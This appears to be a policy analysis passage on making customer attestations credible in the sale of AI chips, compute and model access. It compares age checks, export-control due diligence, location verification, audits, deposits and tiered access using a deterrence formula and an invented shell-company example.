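Age is what people most often state online without any check, and many children give a false age. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in a survey published in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had a declared age of 18 or over. A later survey, reported in 2024, put the figure at 22%. Some of these children never claimed to be adults. An eight-year-old who says she is 13 to join a social network will be listed as 18 when she is 13.

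These surveys cover social media, so they don't measure how many children lied to enter pornographic sites. Such sites typically asked visitors to click a button confirming that they were at least 18. A child who lied faced no penalty, and a site that earned money from every visitor had no reason to question the answer.

The Online Safety Act 2023 doesn't count a user's own declaration of age, by itself, as an age check. Since 25 July 2025, services that allow pornography have had to use methods that Ofcom considers "highly effective" at keeping children out. A site may match a user's face to a photo ID, estimate age from a live image of the face, or ask a bank or mobile network to confirm that the user is an adult. The law doesn't punish children who lie about their age, but Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In December 2025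 it fined AVS Group, an operator of pornographic sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks.

The change has drawbacks. Visits to Pornhub from Britain fell by nearly half in about two weeks, according to the analytics firm Similarweb, and demand rose sharply for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Some of the missing visitors were probably children stopped by the checks. Others were adults who did not want to show identification, or people who had moved to sites without checks or were still visiting through a VPN. The traffic figures don't show how many people were in each group.

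A regulator can abolish self-declaration of age because better checks exist. A passport shows a date of birth, and software can estimate age from a face, with some error near the age limit. Developers of AI models can check identity in the same way, but no document shows what a customer intends to do.

### How the AI case compares

The table sets the four markets beside the sale of AI chips, compute and model access. The entries describe the usual case.

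| Market | Whom a lie harms | Whether the seller gains from believing it | What the seller checks | Who faces punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives precursors, EU | Members of the public | Yes, but usually only a small sale | Identity, company number, and whether the use fits the trade | The buyer or the seller, under national law |
| Synthetic DNA, US policy of 2026 | Potentially a very large number of people | Yes, but usually only a small sale | The customer's identity and the DNA sequence | Federally funded researchers and institutions, through loss of funding |
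| Private investments, US and UK | Mostly the investor | Yes, often a large sum | A questionnaire or signature; income, wealth or a large investment under Rule 506(c) | Mostly the seller |
| Online pornography, UK | The child | Yes, from advertising or subscriptions | Age, by an approved method | The site |
| AI chips, compute and models | Other people, or national security | Yes, and chip and compute orders can be worth millions | Identity and payment; ownership and purpose mostly on the customer's word | The customer, if within reach; the supplier, if it knew or ignored red flags |

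A false statement to an AI supplier, like one to a DNA company, can harm people who took no part in the sale. That is a reason to demand more than a signature, even if a signature is enough for wealthy investors. But an AI supplier has more to gain from a doubtful customer than most chemical sellers do. The European chemical distributor that refuses a suspicious order may lose a few hundred euros, while a data centre that refuses Larkfield loses six months' rent on 1,000 chips.

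AI suppliers are also less able to check the claim that matters. A DNA company can read the sequence before it ships, and a pornographic site can ask for proof of age, but a cloud company has to approve a customer before the work begins. The closest thing it has at signing is the precursor seller's test of whether the stated use fits the buyer's trade, and a well-prepared buyer can pass that. Larkfield's owner used a furniture importer, but the same order from a three-year-old software company would have looked normal.

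## Audits, liability and other ways to back an attestation

A supplier that wants more than the buyer's word needs something in addition to the attestation form. BIS has already faced this problem with chip designers. In 2023 it still let factories rely heavily on what designers told them, but by November 2026 it required many designers to get official approval first.

### Why BIS stopped relying on chip designers

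Most chip designers send their designs to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the silicon. A separate company often packages it into a finished product. The foundry has to know whether that product will exceed the performance limits in the export rules, and it used to rely mainly on what the designer told it. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, whatever the designer said.

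Dishonest designers could get around this. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a customer could order a chip with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors and have a packager build it into something more powerful. Some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the limits anyway. A suspicious foundry might also have signed a contract that barred it from analysing the design file. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies.

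The January 2025 rule reversed the starting point. BIS now presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip. The rule gave foundries and packagers three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer has "approved" or "authorized" status with BIS and, as ArentFox Schiff explains, submits a datasheet or other attestation that the chip's performance is below the limits.
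- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager that BIS has approved attests to the transistor count.

BIS kept attestations but changed who makes them and what they cover. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can compare transistor counts with the packager. It had struggled to test a designer's claims about performance. BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia and Apple, and 24 approved packagers. These companies risk losing their approved status, which BIS can revoke without going to court.

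Authorized status was a temporary route for designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries. The foundry has to complete a KYC form for each designer and report to BIS every quarter. One question on the form is whether any party seems to be overpaying, and an unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag. Designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly because the agency needed more time to process applications.

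In November 2026 BIS narrowed the routes again. According to the National Law Review, it removed the two routes that rely on a foundry's or packager's attestation for designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, riskier countries, including China, Malaysia and Singapore. These designers now generally need approved or authorized status. BIS therefore no longer accepts even a transistor count for them, although it had chosen that measure because a foundry could verify it.

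Prior approval harms some chip designers. Holland & Knight points out that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so any that BIS hasn't already approved face immediate disruption. Prior approval is practical only because few companies design advanced chips. BIS expected the longer deadline to produce about 20 more approved designers. BIS couldn't vet every cloud customer this way, though it might be able to vet the few that rent thousands of chips.

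### What each measure changes

In the deterrence formula, lying is worthwhile when the gain, G, exceeds d × r × c × S, where d is the chance of detection, r the chance of being within prosecutors' reach, c the chance of conviction and S the penalty. Each measure in the table changes at least one term.

| Measure | Main effect | Who bears most of the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and random audits | Raises d | Whoever pays the inspectors | Customers can stage a site |
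| Supplier liability | Raises d, because suppliers look harder | Suppliers | Suppliers may refuse honest customers |
| Chip location checks | Raises d for chips that move | Chip makers and data centres | They don't identify remote users |
| Monitoring of usage patterns | Raises d for false purposes | Cloud providers | Customers can imitate honest use |
| Renewed attestations | Raises c | Customers | The same lie can pass again |
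| Deposits | Adds a loss that doesn't depend on r or c | Customers | Honest start-ups may lack the cash |
| Rewards for informants | Raises d and c | The government or the offender | Informants abroad may be in danger |
| Shared ban lists | Raises S without a trial | Customers on the list by mistake | A new shell company has a clean name |
| Access in tiers | Lowers G at first | Honest customers, who must wait | Patient buyers can wait too |

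### Inspections and supplier liability

The Danish tax experiment is good evidence that people report more honestly when they expect an audit. For data centres, the effect would depend heavily on who hires the auditor. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. However, auditors checking for a customer's hidden owner may have nothing comparable to measure.

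Surprise matters too, since a defendant in the Super Micro case admitted his part in a scheme that allegedly showed an inspector dummy servers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that a bill before Congress calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require random ones. Video tours are cheaper than visits, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that they are easier to fake. It suggests using automatic location checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

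Supplier liability falls on a company that courts can usually reach. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Staff at its Chinese subsidiary knew that one customer's name was an alias for the university. Suppose a cloud company expects to earn $1 million from Larkfield Trading, the invented furniture importer. If it ignores the red flags and faces the same odds as the domestic firm in the deterrence example, its expected penalty is $2.85 million, so it should investigate further or refuse the sale.

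Suppliers often find it easier to refuse a customer than to investigate one. In the shell-company experiment, mentioning penalties led some firms to stop replying to customers they might otherwise have asked for documents. Liability therefore needs to depend on whether the supplier made reasonable inquiries, so that a careful supplier can safely accept a customer.

### Where the chips are

A location check tests whether a chip is where the buyer said it would be. Recent Nvidia chips can prove their identity cryptographically. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the authenticated reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be, and a smuggler can only make the reply slower. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an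 answer in 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a location verification system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that such technology can be brittle and untested at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, concedes that smugglers could fool software more easily than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that hiding a large data centre would require faking the locations of many thousands of chips.

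Congress is close to making some form of check compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, Congress still had to pass that bill. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee's version from March 2026 gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

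The Act may still leave room for attestations. The House Rules Committee's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025) would have let companies headquartered in the US periodically certify that they could account for all their chips, if Commerce found that the companies kept continuous and secure control of them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that company attestations were still an option in November, alongside inspections and location signals. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that a Georgetown University research centre had found in September that location signals were the cheapest of these options.

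The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says a program on each server sends readings to a service run by Nvidia. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for companies that don't comply.

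A location check would find a diverted chip but leave it running. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, stresses that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each chip to verify a licence before connecting. Such a requirement could impose a loss on an owner whom no court can reach.

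None of this would expose Larkfield, which told the truth about where its chips are. The chips would respond promptly from Malaysia while engineers in Shenzhen used them over the internet.

### What the chips are doing

A cloud provider can cheaply compare a customer's stated purpose with its bills, without reading any of its data. Larkfield, for instance, could build its model for Malaysian retailers by adapting an existing one. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) and each token of text:

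- 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens = 4.2 × 10^20 operations
- 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second
- The job takes about 1,050 seconds, or less than 20 minutes

Repeated experiments would take longer, and answering shoppers' questions would occupy some chips for months, though use would drop at night. If all 1,000 chips run at full capacity for weeks, the provider has good reason to ask why.

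There is little evidence on how well this works against dishonest cloud customers. Larkfield could claim to be training a model from scratch, or disguise its work by leaving chips idle at night, though the idle chips would cost it money. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which gives an industry group's view, argues that reporting customers' tasks to the US government would worsen foreign buyers' privacy worries. The provider can avoid most of that problem by keeping the figures to itself and asking the customer to explain them.

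The provider can also have the customer sign again every three months. This replaces a promise not to resell with a statement that is easier to prove false, such as "nobody outside this company has used these chips since 1 January". It also prompts an honest company to disclose that it now has a Chinese parent. But signing again does little to raise the chance of detection unless somebody also checks again. If Larkfield's director supports the same lie with the same register entry each time, the provider learns almost nothing new from her second signature.

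### Deposits and rewards

A deposit can penalise a customer whom no court can reach, but it has to be large. At the original 25% chance of detection, making honesty pay for the foreign shell company takes more than the $3 million in the deterrence example:

- 25% × (deposit + $0.6 million) = $2 million
- Deposit = $7.4 million

The $0.6 million is what a detected liar expects to lose in court. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $8.8 million for six months, so a customer would need nearly twice the rent in cash, which many honest start-ups couldn't raise. American courts may also refuse to enforce the forfeiture of a deposit that is out of proportion to the supplier's likely loss. A provider that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to accuse customers, so a neutral party should hold the money.

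Evidence from the Texas oil and gas industry is fairly encouraging. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied producers after the state required them to have financial cover for damage they might otherwise avoid paying for by going bankrupt. Small producers did less environmental harm, but much of their production moved to larger firms.

Informants can reveal what company papers hide. Somebody in Shenzhen, for example, knows who pays Larkfield's director. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Informants in health care can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but the industry differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill to reward people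 who report chip smuggling.

A reward for reporting also makes it more expensive to keep people silent. If Larkfield's director earns $50,000 for signing and could get $500,000 for reporting the owner, the owner has to pay her more or trust her less. However, an engineer who reports from inside China risks prosecution there, and investigators have to sort real tips from malicious ones.

### Shared lists and access in tiers

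A shared list of banned customers would make each ban a harsher penalty without requiring a trial. Mastercard runs a similar list of merchants that card processors have dropped, and a name normally stays on it for five years. Exclusion from every supplier would badly hurt a real software company, but Larkfield's owner could get around the ban by buying another shell company, unless the list also recorded the director, the bank account and the internet addresses. Such a list needs an appeal process, and competitors that agree to refuse the same customers may need legal protection from antitrust claims.

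Tiered access reduces what a customer can gain from a first lie. Suppose a provider lets new customers rent only 100 chips until they have built up a record, and the shell company's gain falls in proportion, from $2 million to $200,000. Its expected penalty is still $150,000, so lying is barely profitable. The owner could set up ten shell companies, but 1,000 chips spread across separate accounts are much less useful for training one large model. A state-backed buyer may be willing to behave well for a year to qualify for more chips. Much of the burden would fall on honest customers with urgent work, who would also have to wait.

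### Objections and replies

Evidence from banking is the main reason to doubt that more checking is worth the money. Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that controls on money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs over a hundred times what governments recover. Both figures are rough, cover more than KYC and leave out crimes that the controls deterred. A study in Colombia by Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams found that deposits fell in areas with heavy drug trafficking after banks had to tighten their checks, so criminals apparently responded. But the affected banks lent less elsewhere, which hurt small firms. Cloud companies could keep costs lower than banks do by closely questioning only customers who rent hundreds of chips.

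Small providers would still pay proportionately more. GAO found in 2020 that complying with anti-money-laundering rules cost each of the three smallest banks it reviewed about 2% of operating expenses, and each of the three largest under 1%. A size threshold helps, because a stand-alone data centre with fewer than 758 H100s can't exceed the limit in § 744.24, however many Chinese customers it has. Small providers can also share the cost of an outside checking service.

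Any screen also flags honest customers. If ten customers in 10,000 are lying, and a screen flags 80% of liars and 2% of everyone else, it flags eight liars and about 200 honest customers. If the supplier refused everyone flagged, about 96% of those refused would be honest. The supplier can instead treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, set a deadline for its decision, and give someone the power to overturn that decision. This takes staff time, and some honest customers will still give up.

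Identity checks create stores of passports and face scans that thieves want, on top of the privacy complaints that model developers already face. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who breached an outside contractor might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photographs. Suppliers could keep only a signed confirmation that a check took place and leave the documents with whoever did the check. That reduces the number of copies, but a contractor that serves many suppliers becomes a more valuable target. Deleting documents sooner protects customers but makes later investigations harder.

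Dishonest customers can also move to a less careful supplier, much as Chinese demand moved to rented chips in South-East Asia. To counter this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches the rules to the chips, so a Malaysian cloud company that uses Nvidia hardware has to follow them just as an American one does. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or tougher export rules on countries that tolerate evasion. Customers can still turn to Chinese-made chips, or to data centres in the United States, which § 744.24 doesn't cover. If the alternative is slower or more expensive, switching still leaves them worse off.

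Anyone can download an open-weight model without opening an account with a supplier. Checks on model access therefore restrict only the abilities that a closed model has and the best open one lacks. That difference limits G in the formula, so a developer has little reason to demand a passport for abilities that people can download. Running or retraining a large open model still takes many chips, so checks on compute keep more of their value.

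### Ten times the penalty or ten times the detection

The table uses the same invented customers to show how much a government could gain from heavier penalties or better detection. A tenfold increase in the penalty raises S from $20 million to $200 million. A tenfold increase in detection would take d above 100%, so the table raises d only to 100%, which is four times the original rate for the domestic firm and the shell company and almost seven times for the state-backed buyer.

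| | Domestic firm | Foreign shell company | State-backed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from lying | $2 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Expected penalty at the start | $2.85 million | $150,000 | $18,000 |
| Expected penalty with S ten times higher | $28.5 million | $1.5 million | $180,000 |
| Expected penalty with certain detection | $11.4 million | $600,000 | $120,000 |

Neither change alters anyone's decision, because the domestic firm was already better off telling the truth and the other two still profit from lying. Either change would matter for a domestic firm with only a 10% chance of detection, because it would raise the expected penalty from $1.14 million to $11.4 million. The tenfold penalty looks better for the shell company only because the formula assumes a court could collect $200 million from it.

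The table also assumes that the customer keeps its gain even if someone detects the lie. If the provider detects the lie before connecting the chips, the customer gains nothing. With a 25% chance of early detection, the shell company's expected gain falls to $1.5 million, which is still ten times its expected penalty. The two are equal, at roughly $460,000, when the chance is about 77%, and above that the expected penalty is larger. The state-backed buyer would keep trying even at 90%, because its expected gain would be $1 million and its expected penalty $108,000, but nine out of ten attempts would fail.
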